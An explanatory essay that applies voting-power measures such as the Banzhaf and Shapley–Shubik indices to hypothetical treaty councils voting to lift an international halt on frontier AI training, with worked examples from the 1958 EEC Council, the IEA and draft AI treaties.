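# Measuring voting power in weighted votes to lift an international halt on AI development

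## Why voting weight and voting power differ

Voting power is a member's ability to change the result of a vote. In a body where each member has one vote, all members have equal power. Many international organisations use weighted voting, in which some members hold more votes than others. A member's *weight*, meaning the number or share of votes it holds, can be a poor guide to how often its vote matters. A member with 49% of the votes can have the same power as a member with 1%. In the 1958 Council of the European Economic Community, Luxembourg's vote could never change a decision under the main weighted rule.

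Mathematicians and political scientists have had ways to measure the gap between voting weight and voting power for about eighty years. These measures would matter to anyone drafting an international agreement to halt AI development, because a group would have to decide when the halt ends, and its members might well hold unequal votes.

### What a lifting vote decides

A *halt* here means an agreed international stop or cap on training the most advanced AI systems. During training, computers adjust a model's internal parameters, and proposals for a halt often limit how much computing power, or compute, a single training run may use. Compute serves as a proxy for danger because developers can estimate before training how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, a run will take, but nobody can reliably predict what the new model will be able to do. *Toward a Global Regime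 for Compute Governance* (2025) describes such a limit as a "Compute Pause Button". The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, but would let people keep using current AI systems that are safe.

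If the halt is a numerical cap, ending it mostly means raising the cap. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisages a series of gradual increases, the last large enough to effectively end the agreement. A *lifting vote* is a vote on any of these increases, where "yes" means relaxing the halt and "no" means leaving it as it is. Unless the agreement has an expiry date, a failed vote prolongs the halt.

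In principle, the treaty could replace the vote with a condition, and the cap would rise once the world met it. Finke compares several candidates and finds that the ones that are easy to check are often poor indicators of safety. Everyone can tell when a fixed period has run out, for example, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer to develop. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would be a much better sign, but states could argue for years about whether there had been enough of it. Leaving the question to a council of experts would not remove the difficulty, because a government may weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from the experts, or may be more or less cautious. Finke recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions and that the parties accept or reject them, which returns the decision to the states.

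Finke points out that the question of how an agreement should end has received little attention. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for voiding the whole treaty. These agreements mostly regulate what happens when one state wants to leave.

### Where things stand in late 2026

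No international halt was in force in early December 2026. Much of the pressure for a slower pace had come from inside the industry. In July, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging developers to increase AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He wanted a slower pace rather than a stop, and eventually a global agreement that includes China, by the summary of Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without helping to sketch out the details, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

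Some people who wanted slower AI development still opposed letting people like Amodei set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and objected to entrusting him with so much power. The same objection would apply to whichever state held the most votes.

Governments had done less. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days, arguing that it would give China an advantage. At their Washington summit on September 25, he and President Xi agreed to continue an "AI dialogue" but made no binding commitments (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026), but Trump also opposed global rules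 that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). None of these commitments, as reported, limits training or creates a body that could vote to lift a halt.

The treaty proposals have been developed further in writing than in diplomacy. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described international proposals for controlling compute as conceptual or in early negotiation. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

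### Why states might want unequal votes

The compute-weighted councils in later sections are hypothetical examples, included because the reasons that led states to weighted votes elsewhere would come up in this negotiation too. Neither Scher and colleagues nor Finke proposes weighting the vote to lift the halt by compute. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of two, the United States and China, deciding by consensus. Finke would have the parties agree among themselves or, if agreement looks too unlikely, let a designated subset of them decide.

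The main reason to give the strongest states more say is that they may not join otherwise, and a halt needs them more than most treaties do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but left everyone else free, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The leading states therefore have to take part, and they can demand something in return. They could ask for permanent seats with a veto, like those of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, or for votes in proportion to something they have a lot of. Compute is the obvious candidate, since it is also what the halt restricts.

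Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes precedents for weighted votes. Its broad history is useful, but it is a rough research note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, so its details deserve some caution. After the First World War, organisations that managed trade in particular commodities began to weight votes by exports and imports. Weighting suited them because they had narrow functions and members could easily define the criterion. After the Second World War, about a fifth of intergovernmental organisations used weighted votes, around 45% used majority voting with equal votes, and 35% used unanimity. Forethought tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which states set up to head off conflict over deep-sea mining, lost the United States because its members would not agree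 to weighted voting in 1994.

States with few votes have reasons to object to weighted voting. According to Forethought's summary, it leaves them more exposed to exploitation and tends to lower compliance, and developing countries campaigned against it in the 1960s and 1970s. The risks that would justify a halt fall on all of humanity, as Finke stresses, so a country with no large data centres could lose as much from lifting the halt too early as the country with the most. Votes weighted by compute would also favour the states best placed to profit from resuming development. They would formalize an existing concentration of power, since Nighat Dad, who served on the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker that a handful of companies and the few governments that host them already hold the power to slow AI development.

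More votes do not always mean more power, though both sides of this argument tend to assume they do. Under the interim rules of the satellite organisation Intelsat, for example, an important decision needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% of the total, which the United States could not assemble without at least some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which it could assemble without any European votes. The European members could then no longer hold up the decision, even though they had as many votes as before.

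At the International Monetary Fund, amendments and changes to members' financial quotas need 85% of the votes, so any member with more than 15% can block them alone. Only the United States has that many. A member with 14% would have nearly as many votes as one with 16% but would need help to block them.

### A council with three members

The smallest useful example is a council of three members, A, B and C, with 50, 49 and 1 votes. A proposal to lift the halt passes if it gets at least 51 "yes" votes, a threshold called the *quota*. A voting rule of this form is a *weighted voting game*, usually written with the quota first and the members' weights after it, here [51; 50, 49, 1].

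A coalition is any set of members, and a *winning coalition* is one whose members can pass the proposal by all voting "yes". With three members, there are only seven non-empty coalitions to check.

| Members voting "yes" | Votes | Result | Members who could defeat it by switching to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | fails | |
| B | 49 | fails | |
| C | 1 | fails | |
| B and C | 50 | fails | |
| A and B | 99 | passes | A, B |
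| A and C | 51 | passes | A, C |
| A, B and C | 100 | passes | A |

The last column lists the *decisive members*. A member is decisive if changing its vote would change the outcome, given how the others vote. When all three vote "yes", only A is decisive. The proposal would still pass if B switched, because A and C have 51 votes, or if C switched, because A and B have 99. Across the three winning coalitions, A is decisive three times, and B and C once each.

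So B, with 49 votes, has exactly as much power as C, with one. A needs one partner to lift the halt, and either will do. If A refuses, B and C together have 50 votes, one too few. If B and C swapped their "yes" and "no" votes, the result would never change.

(A member can also be decisive on the losing side. If only A votes "yes", B could rescue the proposal by joining. But this is the coalition of A and B seen from the other end, with B about to join instead of about to leave. Each case has such a twin, so counting over the winning coalitions alone leaves nothing out.)

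A is a *veto player*, a member without whom no coalition wins. In a vote to lift the halt, this means A can keep the halt in place indefinitely but cannot end it alone.

If the quota rises by one vote, to 52, A and C fall short with their 51, and the only winning coalitions are A with B and all three together. B becomes a veto player and has the same power as A, the largest member. At a quota of 51, B had only as much power as C, the smallest, and no weights have changed. C is now never decisive, which makes it a *null player* (many authors say "dummy"). It can still attend, speak and cast its vote, but the vote will never affect the result.

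Counts like these measure only the power the voting rule gives each member. If B is a rich country with many allies, it may well have more influence over A than C has. That influence would come from B's wealth and alliances, and B would have it even with only one vote.

### Where the measures come from

In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, proposed measuring a voter's power by the chance that its vote decides the result when everyone else votes at random. His paper went largely unnoticed. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik published a different method, now called the Shapley–Shubik index. Members join a coalition one at a time, and a member's power is the share of possible orders in which its arrival turns the coalition into a winning one. In the council with a quota of 51, A's arrival does this in four of the six orders, and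 B's and C's in one each. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently reached essentially Penrose's idea in 1965, as did the sociologist James Coleman in 1971, so the same measure goes by several names. Coleman also distinguished a member's power to block a decision from its power to bring one about, and both from how easily the body as a whole can act.

Banzhaf's practical target was the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York, which he described as having six members with 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes and a quota of 16. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, and if only one of them voted "yes", the three smallest could not make up the difference, so those three were null players. But Banzhaf seems to have had the quota wrong. The county apparently required 19 votes, which leaves the two largest members one vote short with 18, so a supervisor with a single vote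 can decide the outcome.

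## Writing down the rule for lifting a halt

A mistake like Banzhaf's is easy to make with a treaty because a single voting rule may be spread across several articles. So the first step in measuring anyone's power is to turn the legal text into a voting game.

Suppose a treaty contains the clause "The Council may raise the training limit by a two-thirds vote", and the council has four members, A, B, C and D, with 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes. The clause sounds complete, but nobody can calculate anything from it without answering some more questions:

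1. Who casts the votes, and how many does each cast?
2. Is it two-thirds of all the votes that exist, or of the votes cast?
3. How many members have to attend?
4. What does an abstention count as?
5. Does anything else have to happen, such as a proposal from a secretariat?
6. What happens if the council decides nothing?

The list of members usually shows who votes, but one delegation may vote for several states. KEI's *Voting rights in treaties* (2024) describes treaty language that lets the European Union cast a vote for each of its member states that is a party, even if those states are absent. During negotiations on a pandemic agreement at the World Health Organization, EU negotiators threatened to walk out over a text that would have limited voting to parties present. If one delegation casts 27 votes, the voting game has one player with a weight of 27 instead of 27 players with a weight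 of 1 each.

Two-thirds of 100 votes is 66⅔, so a proposal needs 67. If the fraction refers to all the votes that exist, the rule is [67; 40, 30, 20, 10]. A and B can pass a proposal with their combined 70 votes, and so can A, C and D. B, C and D have only 60 votes together, so they cannot pass a proposal without A, which makes A a veto player.

The result can change if the required fraction is of votes cast rather than of all votes. Suppose A and C vote to lift the halt, D votes against and B abstains. The proposal has 60 votes, which is too few out of 100 but enough out of the 70 cast. B could have defeated it by voting "no". A still has a veto, but must now vote "no" to use it, because if A abstains, B and C can outvote D by 50 to 10.

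A game in which every member votes "yes" or "no" cannot represent abstention. In *Models and reality*, Felsenthal and Machover (2002) complained that virtually all the mathematical work on voting power ignored abstention, and that scholars even misdescribed real rules to fit their models. One of their examples is the UN Security Council, where a permanent member that abstains does not veto the resolution. In 1997 they had proposed the ternary voting game, which makes abstention a third option. They also worked out versions of the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices for it, as Lindner (2008) notes in *A Special Case of Penrose's Limit Theorem When Abstention Is Allowed*. Allowing abstentions raises the number of ways a council of 15 can vote from 32,768 to about 14 million, but a computer can check them all. It is harder to estimate how often governments would abstain. Meir argues in *Tyranny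 of the Minority in Social Choice* that abstention is the norm, though partly with online votes and direct democracy in mind. A government is unlikely to forget about a vote on a halt, but it may well abstain to avoid offending an ally.

If the quota is a share of all existing votes, an abstention has the same effect as a "no", so the simpler model with only "yes" and "no" votes can be used without losing accuracy. This is a good reason to define the quota that way in the clause.

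A quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, also lets opponents block a proposal by staying away. If the council can vote only on proposals from a secretariat, the secretariat is a veto player too, even though it has no seat. Forethought lists several devices that states have used to recognise inequality, including "basic votes", an equal allotment to each member that makes the weighting less unequal, and concurrent majorities, which require a proposal to win in more than one bloc. For a concurrent majority, the analyst writes down one game for each bloc, with its own set of weights, and a proposal passes only if it wins them all.

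### What happens if the vote fails

The last question on the list matters most for a halt. Compare two clauses for the same four members:

- The halt continues unless members with 67 votes vote to lift it.
- The halt lapses after five years unless members with 67 votes vote to extend it.

Both clauses ask for the same supermajority, but the outcomes are very different.

| Members who want the halt to end | Their votes | Continues unless 67 vote to lift | Lapses unless 67 vote to extend |
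|---|---|---|---|
| B | 30 | continues | continues |
| C and D | 30 | continues | continues |
| A | 40 | continues | ends |
| B and C | 50 | continues | ends |
| B, C and D | 60 | continues | ends |
| A and B | 70 | ends | ends |

A can keep the halt in place against everyone else's wishes under the "continues" clause, and can end it against their wishes under the "lapses" clause, because B, C and D have only 60 votes, too few to extend it. Changing the clause from "continues" to "lapses" therefore moves the power to block from the states that want the halt to the states that don't.

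The two clauses are easier to compare if "yes" means "relax the halt" in both, even though members formally vote on an extension under the "lapses" clause. If there are T votes and an extension needs q of them, the halt ends when its opponents hold more than T − q votes, or at least T − q + 1 if votes are whole numbers. The "lapses" clause is therefore the game [34; 40, 30, 20, 10], which mathematicians call the dual of [67; 40, 30, 20, 10]. Four members can divide into supporters and opponents of the halt in 16 ways. The halt ends in 5 of these under the "continues" clause and in 11 under the "lapses" clause.

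For each member, the other three can vote in eight ways. However, under either clause, A is decisive in five of these, B in three, and C and D in one each. An auditor who published only a table of voting power would get the same table for both clauses and could easily miss the change.

A government that fails to turn up also helps whichever outcome is the default, so its absence helps to keep a halt that continues by default and to end one that lapses by default.

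The usual case for a supermajority applies less well to votes on extending a halt. Forethought quotes the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, who observe that a higher quota makes decisions harder to reach but protects states from exploitation, since fewer of them can be outvoted. This argument works best when a failed vote changes little, but if a vote to extend the halt fails, the halt ends for everyone. Raising the quota for an extension from 67 to 80 would let B, with 30 votes, end the halt alone, because the other three have only 70. A drafter who wants a high quota to protect the halt should apply it to votes on lifting the halt.

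### Oil emergencies and a default that switches

One International Energy Agency rule uses both defaults. Oil-importing countries set up the agency in 1974, after an oil crisis, and agreed to restrain demand and share supplies in an emergency. Likumi.lv's text of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, as amended in 2022, lists 30 countries. Each has 3 general votes, and they share another 100 votes according to their oil consumption. The United States has 42 of those, giving it 45 of the 190 votes in total. Japan comes next with 17, and nine countries have only their 3 general votes.

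Emergency measures can start without a vote. If the agency's secretariat finds that the group's oil supply has fallen, or is about to fall, by at least 7% of its consumption, a committee reviews the data and the Governing Board meets. The measures then go ahead unless the board votes within 48 hours to stop, limit or delay them. The process takes at most eight days from the secretariat's report, and countries then have 15 days to act.

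To stop the measures, the board needs a special majority. The countries in favor must have at least 114 votes, which is 60% of the total, and at least 68 of the 90 general votes. Each country has 3 general votes, so the second condition requires 23 countries. In the notation of voting games, a proposal has to win both [114; 45, 17, 10, …] and [23; 1, 1, 1, …]. Any eight countries can block it, because only 22 others remain. A smaller group needs 77 votes to block it. The United States, Japan and Germany together have 72, so they would need a fourth country with at least 5 votes.

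If the secretariat finds that the shortage has eased below the trigger level, the measures end unless a special majority votes to keep them. Without that finding, they continue unless a special majority votes to end them.

| | No finding that the shortage has eased | Finding that the shortage has eased |
|---|---|---|
| If the board does nothing | measures continue | measures end |
| A special majority can | end them | keep them |
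| Any eight countries can | keep them | end them |

The secretariat has no votes, but its finding determines which side needs 23 countries, or 27 if the shortage affects only one country. Any country may ask for a finding, but the agreement does not require the secretariat to make one.

A treaty on AI could copy this. The halt would continue by default until a technical body found that development had become safe enough, and would then end unless a special majority objected. The idea works for oil because everyone can measure a 7% shortfall. Finke's comparison of possible conditions suggests that safety is much harder to measure. The people making the finding would therefore have far more discretion, and governments would fight over their appointment.

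The agreement also treats abstentions inconsistently. An ordinary majority requires 60% of all combined votes but only half of the general votes *cast*, so an abstention has the same effect as a "no" in the first count and is left out of the second. Where the agreement requires unanimity, an abstaining country doesn't block the decision. The board can terminate the agreement by an ordinary majority, which is easier to obtain than the special majority required to end emergency measures without a finding. A treaty on AI is worth checking for similar shortcuts.

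### Two draft treaties with a council

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has produced two drafts with very different councils. The earlier one, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence. Its council would have 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have reserved seats but no veto. A conference of all the parties, each with one vote, would elect the other ten members, with seats spread fairly across the world's regions.

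The technical secretariat, through its director-general, proposes changes to the training limit. The council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus, then accepts the change if a majority of members "present and voting" support it. If all 15 members vote, eight votes are needed, and the rule is [8; 1, 1, …, 1]. But the quorum is two-thirds, or ten members, so six votes are enough if only ten attend and all vote. If "present and voting" excludes abstentions, as it usually does in international organisations, and four of those ten abstain, four of the 15 governments could raise the limit for the world.

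The quorum also helps opponents. Suppose nine members want to lift the halt and six do not. If the six attend and vote "no", they lose. If they stay at home, only nine members attend, one short of a quorum, and the halt continues. When opponents are willing to stay away, lifting the halt takes ten supporters, enough to form a quorum by themselves. The number of votes needed to lift the halt could therefore be anything from four (or fewer, with more abstentions) to ten, depending on who turns up. A drafter could avoid most of this variation by requiring eight votes regardless of attendance.

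The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft is stricter about exceptions than about the general limit, which looks like an accident of drafting. The council can allow particular activities, such as safety evaluations or medical technology, to exceed the limit if two-thirds of it agrees and the director-general considers them safe. Two-thirds of the full council is ten members, so permitting one medical project might take ten votes, while raising the limit for everybody might take six.

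Changing the treaty itself is much harder, because an amendment fails if a single party votes against it. If the council recommends the amendment, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so silence counts as agreement. The draft reserves this procedure for changes to voting procedures and "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles, but it has no test for when a change is fundamental. A tenfold rise in the training limit might count as a technical adjustment and a millionfold rise as the end of the treaty. Somebody would have to decide at what point a rise becomes fundamental, and that decision determines whether lifting the halt takes a majority of the council or the consent of every party.

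In an emergency, the director-general may change the limit at once, but the change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. The director-general would probably use this power to lower the limit after an alarming discovery. The old, looser limit would then return if the council failed to act, and six members could bring it back by staying away. The wording doesn't restrict the director-general to lowering the limit, so a director-general who thought that *not* training a larger model posed a security risk could try to raise it for a month.

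In the later draft, by Scher and colleagues, a proposal fails unless the United States and China both agree, so the game is [2; 1, 1], with two veto players. Other parties can recommend amendments, and the council may invite them to debates, but without a seat they are null players. The council can expand, though each new member would add another veto. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting restrictions, such as a years-long record of success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. These conditions do not change the game, because the same two governments would decide whether they were met.

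Scher and colleagues describe their draft as resilient to short-term pressure to relax the limits, because both governments must agree. This is true of the standing limit but not of emergency changes, which fall under the same 30-day rule and lapse unless both governments approve them. If the director-general lowered the limit after a scare, either Washington or Beijing could restore the looser limit a month later by withholding its approval.

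For less urgent changes, the draft lets the technical body modify the limits and gives each council member a veto. The commentary suggests that a change stands if neither member objects. This rule differs from one requiring both members to approve only when a government says nothing, so a yes-or-no model represents both rules as the same game, [2; 1, 1].

### Rules that expire

AI chips could also enforce a halt themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses chips with a built-in processor that would refuse forbidden computations, such as training runs above a certain size. The processor would accept new rules only if the right parties had signed them cryptographically, so a signature would work as a vote.

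Aarne and Petrie's basic version requires every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, to sign any change. With five approvers, the game is [5; 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. They warn that the most risk-tolerant approver would then dominate, because it could refuse every new restriction. This is true if the approvers start with loose rules, but if they start with a halt, the most cautious approver dominates because it can refuse to relax it.

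The alternative is a weighted vote, in which a change needs *k* out of *n* votes and some states have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie expect any major state to demand enough votes to block changes alone, which they put at "at least *n-k*" votes. That is one vote too few, so a government that negotiated for exactly *n* − *k* would not have a veto. For example, if a change needs 7 votes out of 10, a state with 3 votes cannot block it, because the others still have 7. The state needs 4. In general, blocking takes more than *n* − *k* votes, or at least *n* − *k* + 1 if the votes are whole numbers.

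The rules on the chips would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that owners had to install the latest version. If the approvers had not approved a new version by then, the chips would lock down. This default is harsher than a halt on training, since it would stop ordinary uses of AI too. Aarne and Petrie also consider a fallback that would let chips keep doing basic work, but they think it would be technically difficult at first. To stop one approver from using the threat of a lockdown against the others, they would let some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. An analyst therefore needs two voting games, one for relaxing the rules and one for extending them. With five approvers and a majority rule for extensions, a relaxation needs all five signatures, while three are enough to continue the halt and fewer than three would let the chips lock down.

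The size of that fraction affects how approvers could abuse their power. If an extension needs signatures from two of only three approvers, any two can threaten a lockdown to extract concessions from the third. If one signature is enough, nobody can make that threat, but an approver could publicly agree to tighter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest several remedies, including a device that would prevent an approver from signing two conflicting versions.

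They also mention a "ratchet", under which the rules could only become more permissive. If a halt worked like this, the approvers could never reverse a relaxation, even a mistaken one, so a cautious state would have good reason to ask for a higher quota. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that an update could change which parties approve later updates and how many votes they need. Whoever can pass one update might then be able to change the voting game. The translation should include the quota for changing the voting rule, because a high quota for lifting the halt has little point if a lower one is enough to change that rule.

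Finke recommends a fixed term of five years, which would give the proposed organisation time to draw up its conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions, they "may agree to extend" the agreement by two years, or terminate it. For the analysis, Finke assumes that the parties are China and the members of NATO, 33 states in all.

It is unclear what happens if the parties agree on neither extension nor termination. The agreement "should end after 5 years", which suggests that it would lapse. If an extension needs everyone's consent, any one of the 33 states could then end the halt by refusing to extend it, and the game is [1; 1, 1, …, 1]. But termination is also described as something the parties would agree on. On that reading, the halt continues until they all agree to end it, so any one state can prolong it, and the game is [33; 1, 1, …, 1]. Finke's variation,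 in which a designated subset of the parties could approve the move to the next phase, would reduce the number of states that have to agree, but it would still be unclear what happens if the subset could not agree.

The version that lapses has precedents. Finke's survey cites the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had a 15-year limit, after which the two sides were to agree on a five-year extension. The United States and Russia later extended a successor treaty, New START, by five years, shortly before it was due to expire. Finke also points out that, with a fixed date, AI developers who expected the halt to end could spend the last months preparing to expand, and everyone with a stake in the outcome would know when to lobby. Both problems would be worse if persuading one government out of 33 were enough to end the halt.

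An outvoted state might also leave. Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, whereas both drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute require twelve months' notice and would have the departing state give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. A voting game doesn't include withdrawal, so the translation should list the notice period beside the game. Finke's proposal also lacks a default, which one more sentence would supply: "If the parties agree on neither, the halt continues", or "the halt ends".

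## Calculating voting power: Luxembourg in the 1958 Council

Once a drafter has turned the rule into a voting game, measuring power is mostly counting. The Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, is a good first example because it was small enough to count by hand. From 1958 to 1972 it had six members. In weighted votes, West Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. Under the main rule a proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes, so the game is written [12; 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1].

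### Counting the coalitions

Each of the six states can be in or out of a coalition, so there are 2⁶ = 64 coalitions, including the empty one. States with equal votes are interchangeable, so it is enough to sort the coalitions by how many of the three large states they contain, without listing them all.

- With all three large states, a coalition has at least 12 votes and wins whatever the others do. The other three can vote in eight ways, which gives 8 winning coalitions.
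- With two large states, it has 8 votes and needs 4 more. That takes both Belgium and the Netherlands, since either of them plus Luxembourg brings only 3. There are three pairs of large states, and Luxembourg can be in or out, which gives 6 winning coalitions.
- With one large state or none, it has at most 9 votes and loses.

So 14 of the 64 coalitions win. The next step is to count how often each state is decisive in them.

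France is decisive in 10 winning coalitions. It is decisive in 6 of the 8 coalitions with all three large states. The other 2 include both Belgium and the Netherlands, which together with Germany and Italy have 12 votes without France. France also belongs to 4 of the 6 winning coalitions with two large states and is decisive in all of them. Germany and Italy have the same total.

Belgium is never decisive when all three large states vote "yes", because they already have the 12 votes needed. It is decisive in all 6 winning coalitions with two large states, and so is the Netherlands. Luxembourg could leave any winning coalition without defeating the proposal, so its total is 0.

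This kind of count can be checked with a formula that goes back to Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley, which Sozański (2014) proves in *The Conception of Blocking Power as a Key to the Understanding*. The formula doubles the number of winning coalitions that contain the member and subtracts the number of all winning coalitions. France belongs to 12 of the 14 winning coalitions, so its count is 24 − 14 = 10. Luxembourg belongs to 7, so its count is 14 − 14 = 0.

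### From counts to measures

Write $\eta_i$ for the number of coalitions in which member $i$ is decisive, and $n$ for the number of members. The *Banzhaf measure* is

$$\psi_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

The denominator is the number of ways the other members can vote. If each of them votes by tossing a fair coin, all these ways are equally likely, so the measure is the probability that member $i$ is decisive. For France it is 10/32, or 31.25%.

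The *Banzhaf index* rescales these figures so that they add up to 1:

$$\beta_i = \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \dots + \eta_n}$$

The six states are decisive 42 times in all (10 + 10 + 10 + 6 + 6 + 0), so France's index is 10/42, or 23.8%.

The *Shapley–Shubik index* counts orders instead of coalitions. Suppose the six states declare their support one after another. There are 6! = 720 possible orders (6! means 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and in each of them exactly one state lifts the total to 12 or more. A state's index is the share of orders in which it does so:

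$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that loses without member $i$ and wins with it, where $s$ is the number of members in $S$. Those members can arrive before $i$ in $s!$ orders, and the remaining members can arrive after $i$ in $(n-s-1)!$ orders.

For Belgium there are six such coalitions. Three consist of two large states and the Netherlands, and each accounts for 3! × 2! = 12 orders. The other three also include Luxembourg, and each accounts for 4! × 1! = 24. The total is 36 + 72 = 108 orders out of 720, or 15%. The same calculation for France gives 168 orders.

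| | Votes | Share of votes | Times decisive | Banzhaf measure | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 31.25% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 18.75% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains that Penrose reached the Banzhaf measure by starting with how often a voter gets the result it voted for. In the 64 possible votes, France is on the winning side 42 times, Belgium 38 times and Luxembourg 32 times. Luxembourg's 32 are luck, since a null player agrees with the result half the time. Penrose removed the luck by doubling the success rate and subtracting 1, which for France gives 2 × 42/64 − 1 = 31.25%, the same figure as before. A government without any power would still be on the winning side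 about half the time, and more often if the members usually agree, so it might take years to notice that it had no power.

Felsenthal and Machover also put a price on a vote. Suppose a company will gain $1 million if a proposal passes and lose $1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. Controlling France's vote would be worth up to $312,500 to the company, controlling Belgium's up to $187,500, and controlling Luxembourg's nothing.

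The Banzhaf index is unreliable for comparing different voting rules. In a council of three equal members, each member's Banzhaf index is one-third whether decisions need a majority or unanimity, and so is its Shapley–Shubik index. Raising the quota for lifting a halt from two votes to three would therefore change neither index, although it would halve each member's Banzhaf measure, the chance of deciding the vote, from one-half to one-quarter.

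Adding the measures of several members also does not give their measure as a bloc. France, Germany and Belgium have measures of 31.25%, 31.25% and 18.75%, which add up to 81.25%. If the three agreed always to vote together, they would be a single member with 10 votes and a measure of 75%.

### Why Luxembourg's vote never counted

Luxembourg's single vote could matter only if the other five members cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Their weights are 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2, which are all even, so no combination adds up to 11.

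Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, stresses that this result needs no assumption about how governments behave. It follows from simple arithmetic, whichever index the analyst prefers, yet it is easy to miss. According to Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, the first academic demonstration probably came in 1976, after the six-member Council had gone. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, had already warned that the mathematics of a voting system could hide a bias its designers never intended.

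A quota of 11 or 13 would have avoided the problem. With either, Luxembourg would have been decisive exactly as often as Belgium, which had twice as many votes.

The same test works for any weighted vote. A member with $w$ votes is a null player if the others' "yes" votes can never total between $q - w$ and $q - 1$, where $q$ is the quota. This can also happen when the weights aren't all even. Leech found more null players at the International Monetary Fund, where groups of countries share a director on the executive board. In 2003 the group led by Spain had 92,989 votes, and a majority required 46,495. Spain, Mexico and Venezuela had between 26,000 and 31,000 votes each, so any two of them had a majority. The five Central American members had 9,301 votes between them, too few to give any one of the big three a majority, so all five were null players and the big three were equally powerful.

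Estonia's case is harder to spot from the weights. In the group of Nordic and Baltic countries, it had 902 of the 76,276 votes and was a null player. Its vote would have counted only if the others' "yes" votes had totaled between 37,237 and 38,138, and no combination of the other seven countries' votes gives a total in that range. In a council that based votes on computing power, the weights would probably be just as irregular, so it would be worth running this test on every small member.

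### The decisions where Luxembourg's vote did count

Luxembourg, the textbook example of a null player, had zero voting power in only some of the Council's decisions. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that the treaty contained two rules for weighted votes, both in Article 148 (CVCE, *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*). Where the treaty required a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive, 12 votes were enough. In all other weighted votes, the 12 votes had to come from at least four of the six states.

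This extra condition changes the status of only one coalition. Germany, France and Italy have 12 votes but are only three states, so they can no longer pass a proposal by themselves. They need a fourth state, which can be Luxembourg, and Luxembourg is decisive only in that coalition.

| | Times decisive: 12 votes | Times decisive: 12 votes and four states | Banzhaf index with four states | Shapley–Shubik index with four states |
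|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (each) | 10 | 9 | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 6 | 7 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 2.4% | 1.7% |

Each large state is decisive in one fewer coalition, and each of the other states in one more. The total is still 42, so Luxembourg's Banzhaf index is 1/42. Mayer notes that the two conditions together are equivalent to a single weighted game, [10; 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1]. An auditor can't always simplify a rule this way. The European Union's current rule, which counts both states and population, has no equivalent single set of weights.

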